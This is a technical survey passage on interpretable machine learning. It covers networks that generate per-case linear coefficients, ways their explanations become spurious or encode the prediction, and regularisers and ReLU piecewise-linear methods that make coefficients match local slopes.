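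A separate context helps to determine the coefficients, but it also creates a risk that the generator will predict from the context alone. Suppose a satellite image is enough to identify poor households. The generator can then produce a model with an intercept of 4 for images of poor areas and one with an intercept of −4 for the rest, which give probabilities of 98% and 2%. The coefficients for the survey answers hardly matter as long as they are too small to reverse the result. Al-Shedivat and colleagues call such explanations spurious because the system no longer uses the attributes to predict.

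Al-Shedivat and colleagues expect meaningless coefficients when the context contains the information in the attributes, as when the context is a film review and the attributes are topics drawn from its text. A table row that serves as both context and attributes always meets this condition. The generator may also ignore attributes that predict poorly within each context. No penalty can make such attributes informative, and Al-Shedivat and colleagues argue that the designer should treat low accuracy as a warning in this case.

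An example with points in three dimensions illustrates the failure. Each point's height is its context, and its two horizontal coordinates are its attributes. No single plane separates the two classes, but the height alone identifies the class of every point. The network has a dictionary of two linear models and learns to choose one for each context. Without a remedy, it uses each model only for points of a single class, so neither model's boundary separates points of different classes.

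Their remedy is to reward uncertainty about the outcome when only the generated model is known. The conditional entropy measures this uncertainty:

$$H(Y\mid\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log_2 P(y\mid\theta)\bigr].$$

With two classes, the entropy of the class given the generated model is zero bits if each model always goes with one class, and one bit if the classes are equally common among the cases that share a model. Training adds a term that favours high entropy, while the ordinary loss still penalises inaccurate predictions. The system can achieve both high entropy and accuracy only if its predictions depend partly on the attributes. In the toy example, adding this term leads to two learned planes that separate the classes within their contexts.

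Computing $P(y\mid\theta)$ requires averaging over attributes, so Al-Shedivat and colleagues apply each case's generated model to the attributes of all the cases in a small training batch $B$:

$$q_i(y)=\frac1{|B|}\sum_{j\in B}P(y\mid x_j,\theta_i),\qquad
H(Y\mid\theta)\approx-\frac1{|B|}\sum_{i\in B}\sum_y P(y\mid x_i,\theta_i)\,\log_2 q_i(y).$$

Suppose the batch has four households. A model that relies on its intercept might give all four a 98% probability of being poor. The average is then also 98%, which adds only 0.14 bits to the sum over cases. A model that gives the same households probabilities of 98%, 97%, 3% and 2% has an average of 50%, which adds 1 bit.

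This estimate can be too high because it takes the substitute attributes from all contexts. Suppose every town household has a tap and is not poor, and every village household has no tap and is poor. The generator could produce two slightly different models, one for towns and one for villages, that both rely on the tap. Each model occurs with only one outcome, so the true entropy is zero. But the formula also applies the town model to village households, and the model predicts that they are poor, so the estimate rises to nearly one bit. The estimate shows that the model responds to the tap, but not that the data contain households that could test this response.

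The entropy term can also suppress real differences. If only 20% of households in towns are poor, a correct model for towns has an entropy of 0.72 bits, and pushing that entropy towards one bit would make the model less accurate. The designer therefore has to choose the term's strength carefully.

### What high entropy guarantees

Al-Shedivat and colleagues derive a lower bound on how much the attributes contribute to accuracy. It follows from Fano's inequality, which relates the uncertainty about an outcome to the error rate of the best guess. Let $P_e$ be the error rate of someone who sees the generated model but not the attributes, and let $m$ be the number of classes. Then

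$$H(P_e)+P_e\log_2(m-1)\ge H(Y\mid\theta).$$

The term $H(P_e)$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no question, whether the guess is wrong, so it is at most one bit. Replacing it by 1 and $m-1$ by $m$ gives

$$P_e\ge\frac{H(Y\mid\theta)-1}{\log_2 m} .$$

If the complete system is right with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, the attributes must therefore raise the accuracy by at least

$$\frac{H(Y\mid\theta)-1}{\log_2 m}-\varepsilon .$$

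With two classes, the entropy is at most one bit, so the fraction is never positive. The bound then guarantees nothing, even for a perfectly accurate system whose predictions depend entirely on the attributes.

With ten classes, the entropy can be at most $\log_2 10\approx3.32$ bits. If a system is 99% accurate, an entropy of 2 bits guarantees that the attributes add at least 29 percentage points of accuracy, and the maximum entropy guarantees at least 69. But entropies this high are possible only if many cases share the same generated model. An unrestricted generator can give every image its own coefficients, which identify the image. If the image determines the outcome, as with clear pictures of handwritten digits, the entropy is close to zero even if the coefficients are sensible.

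In the Uganda study, the network nearly always chose one of two models, so the entropy is at least informative there. Al-Shedivat and colleagues estimate it at 0.77 bits for the first model and 0.72 for the second. They conclude that these values, together with the high accuracy, justify confidence in the explanations. Their own bound does not support this conclusion, because with an accuracy of 81.5% it gives $0.77-1-0.185\approx-0.42$ for the first model and −0.47 for the second.

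The entropies suggest that the survey answers contributed little to the accuracy. With two classes, an entropy of 0.77 bits means that about 77.5% of the clusters assigned to a model have the same outcome, and 0.72 bits means about 80%. Someone who knew only which model the network had chosen could therefore predict the outcome correctly in 77.5% to 80% of cases. The full network's accuracy of 81.5% is at most four percentage points higher, which is less than the sampling error of a test on 142 clusters.

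This is hard to reconcile with the other results, because the choice of model depends on the images alone and a logistic regression on the images reached only 62.5%. Perhaps the generator extracted much more from the images than the regression did, or the entropies, which Al-Shedivat and colleagues call approximate, are far off. If both groups mostly have the same outcome, always guessing it would have beaten both logistic regressions. One could settle how much the survey answers add by reporting how often the chosen model's most common outcome is correct on the test clusters.

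### Explanations that encode the prediction

Researchers have found a similar failure in systems that explain a prediction by selecting a few important inputs. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) studied systems in which a selector network chooses the inputs and a predictor network receives only those. When both networks train together, they can develop a code in which the choice of inputs signals the answer. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) gives the example of a selector that chooses a full stop from a text whenever the answer is positive and a comma whenever it is negative. The predictor can then recover the answer perfectly, although the punctuation has nothing to do with it.

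Jethani and colleagues prove that such codes can be optimal. If the inputs determine the class, there are at least as many inputs as classes, and training penalises the number of selected inputs, then the best solution selects at most one input per case, whose position is enough to indicate the class. In their experiment on handwritten digits, a method called L2X selected a single pixel per image and classified 96.0% of the images correctly.

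A separate evaluator, EVAL-X, is used to detect codes. It is trained on images from which each pixel is removed with a probability of one half. Because the removal is random, EVAL-X can learn only from the values of the remaining pixels, not from which ones remain. Its accuracy was 11.4% on the pixels that L2X selected, hardly better than guessing among ten digits. For a second method, INVASE, the accuracy fell from 93.1% to 50.3%.

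Their own method, REAL-X, trains the predictor on random selections so that it can't learn a code together with the selector. REAL-X's accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 86.7%. Two radiologists also ranked the explanations of four methods for 50 chest X-rays. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the next best method had 2.29.

Jethani and colleagues warn that a network that outputs the parameters of a linear model can encode the outcome in those parameters. The poverty models with intercepts of 4 and −4 are an example. The network encodes the outcome in its choice of model instead of its choice of pixel, and the attributes are as irrelevant to the prediction as the pixel's colour.

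In a less obvious form of encoding, the explanation leaves out an input that determines which other inputs matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury. In a patient with chest pain, an abnormal value makes a heart scan informative about the risk of death, while a normal one may make a chest X-ray more useful. An explanation that shows only the scan or only the X-ray omits the troponin value that determined which one was chosen.

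*Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) gives a definition that covers both forms. Let $v$ be the set of inputs that the explanation shows, $x_v$ their values, and $E_v$ a variable that is 1 if the method chose to show exactly that set. The explanation encodes if, for a nonzero share of cases, the outcome $y$ still depends on $E_v$ once $x_v$ is known. The choice of inputs then provides information about the outcome beyond what their values provide.

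One of their examples has three fair coin tosses, here called $x_1$, $x_2$ and $c$, each 0 or 1. The outcome equals $x_1$ with 90% probability if $c=1$, and $x_2$ with the same probability if $c=0$. The explanation shows $x_1$ when $c=1$ and $x_2$ when $c=0$, but never shows $c$. When it shows $x_1$, the outcome matches that value 90% of the time. Over all cases, however, the outcome matches $x_1$ only 70% of the time, because $x_1$ is irrelevant in half of them, so the other 20 percentage points come from the hidden $c$.

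EVAL-X does not reliably detect this encoding. Its score is the average log-probability of the outcome given only the displayed values, which for the encoding explanation is $0.9\ln0.7+0.1\ln0.3\approx-0.44$. An explanation that always shows $c$ encodes nothing, but it scores only $\ln0.5\approx-0.69$ because $c$ alone does not help to predict the outcome. EVAL-X therefore ranks the encoding explanation higher. Puli and colleagues prove that an explanation with the best possible EVAL-X score never encodes. Reaching that score here would require showing both $c$ and the relevant coin, but the explanation can show only one input.

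They therefore propose a score called STRIPE-X, which subtracts a penalty for the information in the choice itself:

$$\text{STRIPE-X}=\text{EVAL-X}-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[I(E_v;\,y\mid x_v)\bigr].$$

The mutual information $I$ is zero if the choice gives no information beyond the displayed values. In the coin example it is about 0.10, so with their setting of $\alpha=20$ the score falls to about −2.5. A score below −0.69, the score for guessing between two equally common outcomes, suggests encoding. But $\alpha$ may have to be very large to penalise slight encoding enough, and then small errors in estimating the mutual information can make good explanations score badly.

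Using this score, Puli and colleagues found that REAL-X can encode too. They built images in which the colour of one part determined which of two animal pictures set the label. When REAL-X could select only one of four patches, it selected the relevant animal picture in every image and left out the colour.

In 2024, Puli and colleagues also found encoding in explanations by Llama 3, a language model from Meta. Each short text described a day with one adjective and a film with another. In some texts, the final sentence was an instruction to swap the adjectives, and in the others it left them as they were. The researchers asked the model to judge the sentiment about the film and to list all the words it had relied on. For more than 70% of the texts, the model listed the correct adjective but left out the final sentence, which determined which adjective applied to the film. The STRIPE-X score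 was −2.78.

Their definition concerns selected inputs, but it also clarifies what a generated linear model needs to show. For the coin tosses, a good coefficient generator would take $c$ as the context and produce a model that uses only $x_1$ when $c=1$ and only $x_2$ when $c=0$. These coefficients are correct, and the predictions do depend on the attributes, but a reader who sees the coefficients without $c$ is like a doctor who sees the heart scan without the troponin value.

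## Training the coefficients to match local slopes

When a system uses the same table row as both context and attributes, changing an attribute also changes the generated model, so the attribute's coefficient gives only part of its effect on the prediction. The local slope gives the full effect of a small change, which is what a bank customer needs when asking how a slightly higher income would change the prediction. Several research groups have therefore trained networks so that a linear model agrees with the local slopes, or with the network's predictions for nearby cases.

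### Why a coefficient can differ from the slope

Write the prediction as $f(x)=b(x)+\sum_j w_j(x)\,x_j$. By the product rule, its slope in attribute $k$ is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_k}=w_k(x)+\frac{\partial b}{\partial x_k}+\sum_j x_j\,\frac{\partial w_j}{\partial x_k}.$$

The last two terms come from the change in the generated model. Both are zero if the context is separate from the attributes.

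A worker's daily pay is a simple example. If $x_1$ is the number of hours and $x_2$ the hourly wage in dollars, the pay is $f=x_1x_2$. Someone who works 8 hours at 20 dollars earns 160. One more hour adds 20 dollars, and one more dollar an hour adds 8. Each row of the table describes a generator that gives the correct pay for every worker:

| Intercept | Coefficient of hours | Coefficient of wage | Generated model for this worker |
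|---|---|---|---|
| $0$ | $x_2$ | $0$ | 20 × hours |
| $0$ | $x_2/2$ | $x_1/2$ | 10 × hours + 4 × wage |
| $x_1x_2$ | $0$ | $0$ | 160 |
| $-x_1x_2$ | $x_2$ | $x_1$ | −160 + 20 × hours + 8 × wage |

Only the generator in the last row gives each input a coefficient equal to its slope. The generator that divides the product equally gives hours a coefficient of 10, which is half the slope of 20 dollars per hour. The other 10 dollars come from the coefficient of the wage, which rises by ½ with each extra hour and is multiplied by the wage of 20.

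Matching the slopes makes the contributions harder to interpret. Hours and wage now contribute 160 dollars each, which adds up to twice the actual pay, and an intercept of −160 dollars removes the excess. The coefficients correctly predict the effect of a small change, but the contributions no longer divide the pay into shares.

Users of LocalGLMnet can examine the product-rule terms instead of trying to remove them. Scognamiglio (2023) describes how to find interactions from the gradient of each coefficient. If the coefficient of hours depends only on hours, the hours term does not interact with any other attribute. In the equal division above, the coefficient of hours rises by ½ for each extra dollar of wage, which shows that hours and wage interact.

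### The self-explaining neural network

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, start from the model $f(x)=w(x)\cdot x$ and point out that, without further constraints, it is no easier to interpret than any other deep network. Their self-explaining neural network is meant to behave like a linear model around each case. For images, it replaces the raw attributes with a few learned concepts $h(x)$, so that $f(x)=w(x)\cdot h(x)$.

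Their stability condition limits how fast the coefficients can change. For every case $x_0$ there must be a distance $\delta>0$ and a number $L$ such that

$$\lVert w(x)-w(x_0)\rVert\le L\,\lVert h(x)-h(x_0)\rVert\quad\text{whenever}\quad\lVert x-x_0\rVert<\delta .$$

Both $L$ and $\delta$ can differ from case to case, because Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola think a single limit for the whole data set might be too restrictive. The condition does not constrain the concepts themselves. Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019) exploited this in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models* by slightly altering an image of a 9 so that its concepts resembled those of a 2.

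With raw attributes, the condition excludes very little. Any differentiable coefficient function satisfies it, since $L$ can be as large as necessary. Even the misleading coefficient $(x_1+3x_2)/x_1$ from the previous section satisfies it wherever $x_1$ is not zero. The size of $L$ is therefore what matters in practice.

A small $L$ is not always better, though. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, distinguish the sensitivity of an explanation from the sensitivity of the model. If a model's behaviour changes quickly from one case to the next, a faithful explanation must change quickly too. A strict limit makes the explanation insensitive to all small changes in the input, including those that alter the prediction. The paper recommends making explanations only as stable as faithfulness allows.

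In training, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola penalise the gap between slopes and coefficients. For raw attributes the loss is

$$\ell(f(x),y)+\lambda\,\lVert\nabla f(x)-w(x)\rVert ,$$

where $\nabla f$ is the vector of local slopes. With learned concepts, the penalty first converts the coefficients into slopes for the raw input by the chain rule. Unlike the stability condition, this penalty does discourage the misleading coefficient. For the row $(2,\ 4)$ and the outcome $x_1+3x_2$, the coefficients are 7 and 0 but the slopes are 1 and 3, so the gap is $\sqrt{6^2+3^2}\approx6.7$. For the true coefficients it is zero.

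The penalty reduced accuracy only slightly on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The network classified 99.11% of the 10,000 test images correctly without the penalty and 98.7% with the strongest penalty ($\lambda=1$), a difference of about 41 images. The network that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used to illustrate their explanations had a milder penalty and was 99.03% accurate.

They also tested the penalty on breast cancer data and on COMPAS, a data set of criminal defendants and the risk scores a company's algorithm gave them. There was generally a tradeoff between stability and accuracy, but the penalty often raised accuracy, probably by reducing overfitting. With default settings, the network's accuracy on COMPAS was 82.02%, compared with 78.54% for logistic regression.

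One COMPAS example compares two people who differ only in whether the data record them as African American. With the penalty, the network gave them more consistent explanations. But this attribute is either 0 or 1, and a slope describes the effect of a tiny change that no real case can undergo. The function could be flat at both 0 and 1 and still rise steeply in between. An auditor who wants to know whether race affects the prediction should compare the two predictions directly.

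Researchers still use the 2018 penalty. For example, *Self-Explaining Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Network Resource Allocation* (2025) describes a system whose training loss includes it.

### What a perfect match implies

How much the penalty restricts a network depends on the intercept, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola leave out of their formulas. Suppose there is no intercept and the coefficients equal the slopes everywhere. Then

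$$f(x)=x\cdot\nabla f(x).$$

To see what this means, multiply all the attributes of a case by the same positive number $t$ and let $\varphi(t)=f(tx)$. The chain rule gives

$$\varphi'(t)=x\cdot\nabla f(tx)=\frac{(tx)\cdot\nabla f(tx)}{t}=\frac{\varphi(t)}{t}.$$

The solutions of this equation are proportional to $t$, so $f(tx)=t\,f(x)$, which means that doubling every attribute doubles the prediction. Mathematicians call such functions homogeneous of degree one.

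Daily pay does not have this property, because twice the hours at twice the wage give four times the pay. So no generator without an intercept can match both slopes. A constant intercept, such as the one in Richman and Wüthrich's LocalGLMnet, does not help, because the same restriction applies to the rest of the formula. This is why LocalGLMnet's coefficient for a squared term was half the slope.

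If the function is also smooth at the origin, the restriction is much stronger. Since $f(x)=f(tx)/t$ for every positive $t$, we can let $t$ shrink towards zero, which gives

$$f(x)=\nabla f(0)\cdot x .$$

This is an ordinary linear model with the same coefficients for every case. Any other solution must have a kink at the origin, which in standardised data is the average case. One example is the distance from the origin, $\sqrt{x_1^2+x_2^2}$. Its slopes are 1 and 0 at $(0.01,\ 0)$, and −1 and 0 at $(-0.01,\ 0)$. Two almost identical cases therefore get opposite coefficients for the first attribute, and the penalty is zero for both. Real training only reduces the gap between coefficients and slopes, and only at the training cases, so a network's coefficients can change much less abruptly than this.

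With a free intercept, the penalty does not restrict the function at all. For any differentiable $f$, the generator can use

$$w(x)=\nabla f(x),\qquad b(x)=f(x)-x\cdot\nabla f(x).$$

The generated model is then the tangent plane of $f$ at the case, as in the last row of the pay table. Its coefficients are the gradient, which standard software can compute for any deep network. The penalty ensures that the displayed coefficients are the correct slopes, but $f$ can be as complicated as before.

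Correct slopes can also be useless for predicting the effect of larger changes. The function $f(x)=x+0.1\sin(50x)$ never differs from $x$ by more than 0.1, so over long distances it rises by about one unit per unit of $x$. But its slope is $1+5\cos(50x)$, which is 6 at $x=0$ and about −4 at $x=0.063$. Using these slopes to predict the effect of adding 0.5 to $x$ would give changes of 3 and −2, when the actual change from either point is about 0.5.

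The tangent plane is reliable only where the function has little curvature. If $M$ is the largest absolute second derivative in any direction between $x$ and $x+d$, then

$$\bigl|f(x+d)-f(x)-\nabla f(x)\cdot d\bigr|\le\tfrac12M\lVert d\rVert^2 .$$

For daily pay, the error is exactly the change in hours times the change in the hourly wage. It is 1 dollar if the hours rise by 1 and the wage by 1 dollar, and 40 dollars if the hours rise by 4 and the wage by 10 dollars. For the wavy function, $M$ is 250, so the bound exceeds 1 when $x$ changes by 0.09 or more.

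### Training for a good linear fit nearby

Plumb, Perer and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, raise the same objection to tangents and penalise poor linear fits over a whole neighbourhood. Their method, ExpO, works with an ordinary deep network that does not generate coefficients. For each training case it samples $m$ points nearby, computes the network's predictions for them, fits a linear model by least squares, and adds the remaining error to the training loss:

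$$\min_{\beta}\ \frac1m\sum_{k=1}^{m}\bigl(f(\tilde x_k)-\beta\cdot\tilde x_k\bigr)^2 .$$

A steep but straight function incurs no penalty, because the linear model fits it perfectly. The designer can also choose the width of the neighbourhood. However, the fit needs more sampled points than there are attributes, and the computation grows with the cube of the number of attributes. A version that varies one randomly chosen attribute at a time needs less computation.

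Plumb and colleagues tested ExpO on seven regression problems. It reduced the error of post-hoc explanations by at least about 25%, and often by more than half. The predictions were about as accurate as before on four of the data sets and more accurate on the other three.

A user study also tested whether the explanations helped people complete a task. Participants had to raise a house's predicted price to a target range by changing one attribute at a time, and saw a new explanation after each change. The 54 participants whose results counted needed an average of 8.0 changes with the ExpO network and 11.5 with the ordinary one. Twenty-eight found the ExpO explanations more useful, 11 preferred the others, and 15 had no preference. The task depends on knowing what a change will do, so it is a more relevant test than the size of a penalty. But some people preferred the ordinary network because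 its larger coefficients made them expect faster progress.

Plumb and colleagues also compared ExpO with the self-explaining network on breast cancer data. One version of ExpO was more accurate than the self-explaining network but somewhat harder to explain. Another, with a stronger penalty, was about as accurate and easier for post-hoc methods to explain. This comparison favours ExpO, since the self-explaining network does not need a post-hoc method. Its own coefficients explained it roughly as well as post-hoc methods explained the strongly penalised ExpO network.

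### Local Fidelity Regularization

Hammer and colleagues apply the neighbourhood idea to mesomorphic networks, where the generated model can replace the fitted one. They first consider penalising the squared gap between coefficients and slopes, but reject this for two reasons. A deep network's slopes can fluctuate over tiny distances, as in the wavy example. Training would also have to differentiate the network twice, once to find the slopes and again to adjust the weights, which takes more time and memory.

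Their alternative is Local Fidelity Regularization. For a case $x_i$, the anchor, it chooses a nearby case $x'$ at random and takes a random point on the line between them:

$$\tilde x_k=x_i+\alpha_k\,(x'-x_i),\qquad 0\le\alpha_k\le1 .$$

Interpolation provides nearby points even when real cases are far apart, as they usually are in data with many attributes. The anchor's generated model then makes a prediction for the new point, and the penalty compares it with the prediction of the full network, which generates a new model for that point:

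$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Bigl(f(\tilde x_k)-b(x_i)-\sum_j w_j(x_i)\,\tilde x_{kj}\Bigr)^2 .$$

Training adds this penalty, weighted by $\gamma$, to the usual loss and the L1 penalty. Each of the $K$ points needs a pass through the network, so this method saves computation over differentiating twice only if $K$ is small.

The penalty covers both slopes and curvature. If $d=\tilde x_k-x_i$ is small and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, the difference inside the square is approximately

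$$\bigl(\nabla f(x_i)-w(x_i)\bigr)\cdot d+\tfrac12\,d^{\top}Hd .$$

The first term is zero if the coefficients equal the slopes, and the second is zero only if the function is straight in the direction of the neighbour. Training can therefore reduce the penalty by correcting the coefficients or by straightening the function.

The choice of neighbours matters. In the earlier example, the row $(2,\ 4)$ has the outcome $x_1+3x_2=14$, and we assume that the full network predicts perfectly. The point $(3,\ 4)$ is halfway between the row and a neighbour at $(4,\ 4)$, whose outcome is 16, while $(3.5,\ 3.5)$ is halfway between the row and a neighbour at $(5,\ 3)$, whose outcome is 14, the same as the row's.

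| Generated model for (2, 4) | Squared gap at (3, 4) | Squared gap at (3.5, 3.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficients 1 and 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Coefficients 7 and 0 | 36 | 110.25 |
| Coefficients 0 and 3.5 | 1 | 3.06 |
| Intercept 14, coefficients 0 and 0 | 1 | 0 |

Hammer and colleagues choose neighbours with a similar outcome or, in classification, from the same class. But a neighbour with the same outcome cannot reveal that a model relies entirely on its intercept. A classifier could give every case of one class an intercept of 4 and every case of the other an intercept of −4, with all coefficients at zero. The penalty would be zero as long as the interpolated points get the same intercept as their class. Including neighbours from other classes, as Kadra and colleagues did in their half-moon test, would reveal the problem.

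The penalty worked well in the simulation where the original mesomorphic network had put nearly everything into its intercept. The table shows the same test case as in the previous section:

| | True value | Multilayer generator with the penalty | Residual generator with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 0.968 | 0.968 | 0.967 |
| Coefficient of $x_1$ | 0.667 | 0.656 | 0.567 |
| Coefficient of $x_2$ | 0.905 | 0.913 | 0.904 |
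| Mean squared error on all test cases | 0.0100 | 0.0118 | 0.0244 |

With the multilayer generator, the penalty brings both coefficients within 2% of the true slopes; without it, they were −0.005 and 0.009. The residual generator still makes the coefficient of $x_1$ 15% too small, but its prediction error is 45% lower than without the penalty. In this simulation, the neighbours evidently varied enough despite their similar outcomes. The comparison again covers only one of the 500 test cases.

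The two attributes in the simulation were also independent. Suppose instead that they had equal values in every case, for instance because both recorded the same measurement. The coefficients $(2,\ 0)$, $(1,\ 1)$ and $(0,\ 2)$ would then give identical predictions for all real cases and for every point between them. A network could use any of these pairs without incurring a penalty, because its coefficients would match its own slopes. The penalty makes the coefficients describe the network correctly, but the data may not determine which attribute is responsible for the outcome.

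### Results on seven real data sets

Hammer and colleagues then compared the methods on seven classification problems from OpenML, a public collection of data sets. The table gives the AUROC, called AUC earlier, on a scale from 0 to 1. The last three data sets in the table come from a machine-learning competition. CatBoost combines many decision trees.

| Data set | Attributes | Logistic regression | CatBoost | Mesomorphic network | With the penalty |
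|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk (Credit-g) | 20 | 0.784 | 0.800 | 0.794 | 0.784 |
| Software defects | 21 | 0.782 | 0.772 | 0.749 | 0.783 |
| Blood donation | 4 | 0.734 | 0.689 | 0.693 | 0.717 |
| Credit card approval | 14 | 0.915 | 0.937 | 0.918 | 0.932 |
| Christine | 1,636 | 0.787 | 0.818 | 0.787 | 0.752 |
| Jasmine | 144 | 0.825 | 0.849 | 0.816 | 0.855 |
| Fabert | 800 | 0.913 | 0.937 | 0.895 | 0.905 |
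| Average | | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.808 | 0.818 |

The penalty raised the average from 0.808 to 0.818 and improved the result on five of the seven data sets. These results have no margins of error, and some of the data sets are small. The blood donation data, for example, cover only 748 people.

Logistic regression, whose coefficients are fixed, averaged 0.820. It equalled or beat the penalised network on four data sets, and CatBoost's average was only 0.009 higher. On most of these problems, there was therefore little to gain from letting the coefficients vary. Either the attributes have much the same effect for everyone, or the data are too few or too noisy to show the differences. An analyst who wanted readable coefficients would usually do better with logistic regression, which is about as accurate and leaves only one model to check.

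The penalty discourages curvature, so it may have produced the improvement by making the network more like a linear model, which suits these data. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the penalised network beat logistic regression by 0.017 on credit card approval and by 0.030 on Jasmine, where it also beat CatBoost. Hammer and colleagues could test the idea by reporting how much the generated coefficients vary between cases on each data set. Varying coefficients might have more of an advantage on the largest OpenML data sets, which they left out because of the computation required.

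The penalty lowered the AUROC on two data sets, from 0.794 to 0.784 on Credit-g and from 0.787 to 0.752 on Christine, which has by far the most attributes. On Christine and Fabert, tuning on the validation data selected a strength of $\gamma=20$, although a weaker penalty such as 0.5 gave clearly better results on the test data. Hammer and colleagues attribute this to the high variance of the results on data with so many attributes.

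Their proposed rule for choosing $\gamma$ could also lead to penalties that are too strong. It maximises the average of the AUROC and a fidelity ratio,

$$R=\frac{I_0}{I_\gamma+I_0},$$

where $I_\gamma$ is the average squared gap on the validation data with the penalty and $I_0$ is the gap without it. With no penalty, $R$ is 0.5. A penalty that removes 98% of the gap raises it to 0.98, which would outweigh a fall of almost 0.48 in the AUROC. Hammer and colleagues found that the rule usually selected a strength close to the most accurate one. But a bank that could not accept a loss of accuracy would be safer setting a minimum AUROC first and then choosing the strength with the smallest gap.

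### Restricting the generator instead

Some designers rely on the structure of the generator instead of penalising slopes. In *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026) tested several generators that produce a coefficient for every pixel of an image, using simple pictures of shapes. One with a plain final stage classified the images accurately, but its coefficients marked the relevant shapes hardly better than chance. Generators that built the grid of coefficients from local patterns marked the shapes much better, even though the training loss depended only on the predictions.

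This approach relies on the fact that neighbouring pixels in an image usually belong to the same object. The columns of a bank's customer table are not arranged this way, so a generator for tables needs a different constraint.

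## Exact linear pieces inside ordinary deep networks

Many ordinary deep networks, including those whose hidden units are ReLUs, are already exactly linear around almost every case, so they need no penalty to make their coefficients match the local slopes. A ReLU outputs zero for negative inputs, so each case switches some units on and others off. While that pattern stays the same, the network is a single linear equation.

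### Working out the coefficients

Knauth (2020), in *The Self-Simplifying Machine*, gives a network small enough to work through by hand. It has two attributes, three units in the first hidden layer and two in the second:

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(3x_1+2x_2+2),\quad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1+x_2-1),\quad h_3=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-1),$$

$$g_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(2h_1+h_2-5h_3-2),\quad g_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(7h_2-4h_3+1),\qquad s=g_1-4g_2-5 .$$

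For the case $(2,\ 1)$, the inputs to the first three units are 10, −2 and 1, so $h_2$ is off. The inputs to the next two are 13 and −3, so $g_2$ is off as well, and the logit is $13-5=8$.

A unit that is off contributes nothing, and a unit that is on passes its input along unchanged. We can therefore delete $h_2$ and $g_2$ and drop the ReLU from the others:

$$s=2(3x_1+2x_2+2)-5(x_1-1)-2-5=x_1+4x_2+2 .$$

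The local coefficients are 1 and 4, the intercept is 2, and the equation again gives 8. For larger networks, let $W_l$ and $b_l$ be the weights and constants of layer $l$, and let $D_l$ be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every active unit and a 0 for every inactive one. With two hidden layers,

$$w=W_3D_2W_2D_1W_1,\qquad b=W_3D_2\,(W_2D_1b_1+b_2)+b_3 .$$

The equation holds for every case with the same pattern of active units. Each unit's state corresponds to one linear inequality in the attributes, so these cases fill a region with flat sides. Here, three of the five inequalities are enough to define the region: $x_1>1.25$, $x_2<x_1+1$ and $x_1+4x_2+7>0$. Small changes to the attributes within the region do not change the coefficients, so each coefficient is also the local slope.

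### Reading the pieces out of a trained network

Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, automated this calculation in a method called OpenBox. It runs every training case through the network and records which units are active. For each new pattern of active units, it stores the linear classifier and the inequalities that define the region of inputs producing that pattern. The inequalities show why a case gets its particular coefficients.

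A network with $N$ hidden ReLUs has $2^N$ possible patterns, but the training data may produce few of them. On 20,000 points in a plane, a network with 22 hidden units used 266 of about 4.2 million patterns. Two networks with 10 hidden units each were trained on small pictures of clothing. Of 1,024 possible patterns, one network used 78 to tell ankle boots from bags, and the other used 23 to tell coats from pullovers. A new picture can still land in a region that no training picture reached, and OpenBox then has to add that region's classifier to the list.

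On 600 test pictures from each task, the classifiers OpenBox extracted reproduced the network's predictions exactly. LIME's fitted models did not, and for coats and pullovers they were often far off. OpenBox has an advantage because it uses the network's weights, while LIME uses only its outputs.

The exact coefficients were sometimes hard to read. The coat-and-pullover network classified 86.8% of the test pictures correctly, compared with 83.9% for logistic regression, but its coefficients for the 784 pixels looked cluttered. Chu and colleagues retrained it with constraints that made the weights sparse and non-negative. The new coefficients highlighted the collar and breast of the coat, and accuracy was 86.7%.

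Knauth merges the pieces into a simpler network with a method called flattening. It collects the linear equations from all the regions, turns each one into a ReLU in a single hidden layer, and fits a logistic regression to the outputs of these units. With one hidden layer, each unit switches on at a fixed straight line or plane, whereas the boundary of $g_2$ in the small network above bends whenever it crosses a boundary of $h_2$ or $h_3$. Flattened networks were about as accurate as the originals in Knauth's initial tests. But a flattened network is a new model, so its coefficients explain its own predictions, not those of the original network.

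In *Linear Iterative Feature Embedding*, Sudjianto, Qiu and colleagues (2021) build a similar single layer without training a deep network. They train several small ReLU networks on overlapping parts of the data and pool the units.

### Pruning the network so that the pieces are sparse

Høyheim, Skaaret-Lund and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Bayesian Deep Learning through Input-skip Latent Binary Bayesian Neural Networks*, try to simplify the pieces during training. In a Bayesian neural network, every weight has a probability distribution instead of a single value. Here each weight also has a probability of being needed, and the method removes weights for which this probability is below one half. The attributes can enter any layer directly, so the method can remove the hidden layers if a linear model is good enough.

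This happened on a set of breast cancer data. The network kept between three and six of its 5,580 weights, all of them direct links from an attribute to the output, so every patient got the same linear model. Its typical accuracy was 96.5%, compared with 98.2% for a Bayesian linear model, a difference of one patient among the 57 test cases.

Data on abalone, a shellfish whose age shows in the rings of its shell, needed a nonlinear network. Høyheim and colleagues show the local coefficients for three animals, and the coefficient for meat weight differs between them. They also draw many sets of network weights from the learned distributions and compute the coefficients for each set, which gives every coefficient a range of uncertainty. LIME and the generators described so far do not provide this range by default.

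The ReLU network from which the researchers read local coefficients kept 1,115 weights and was 95.5% accurate. Their higher figure, 97% accuracy on handwritten digits with only 935 of 1.3 million weights, does not apply to these explanations because it comes from a network that used sigmoid units, whose curves have no exactly linear pieces.

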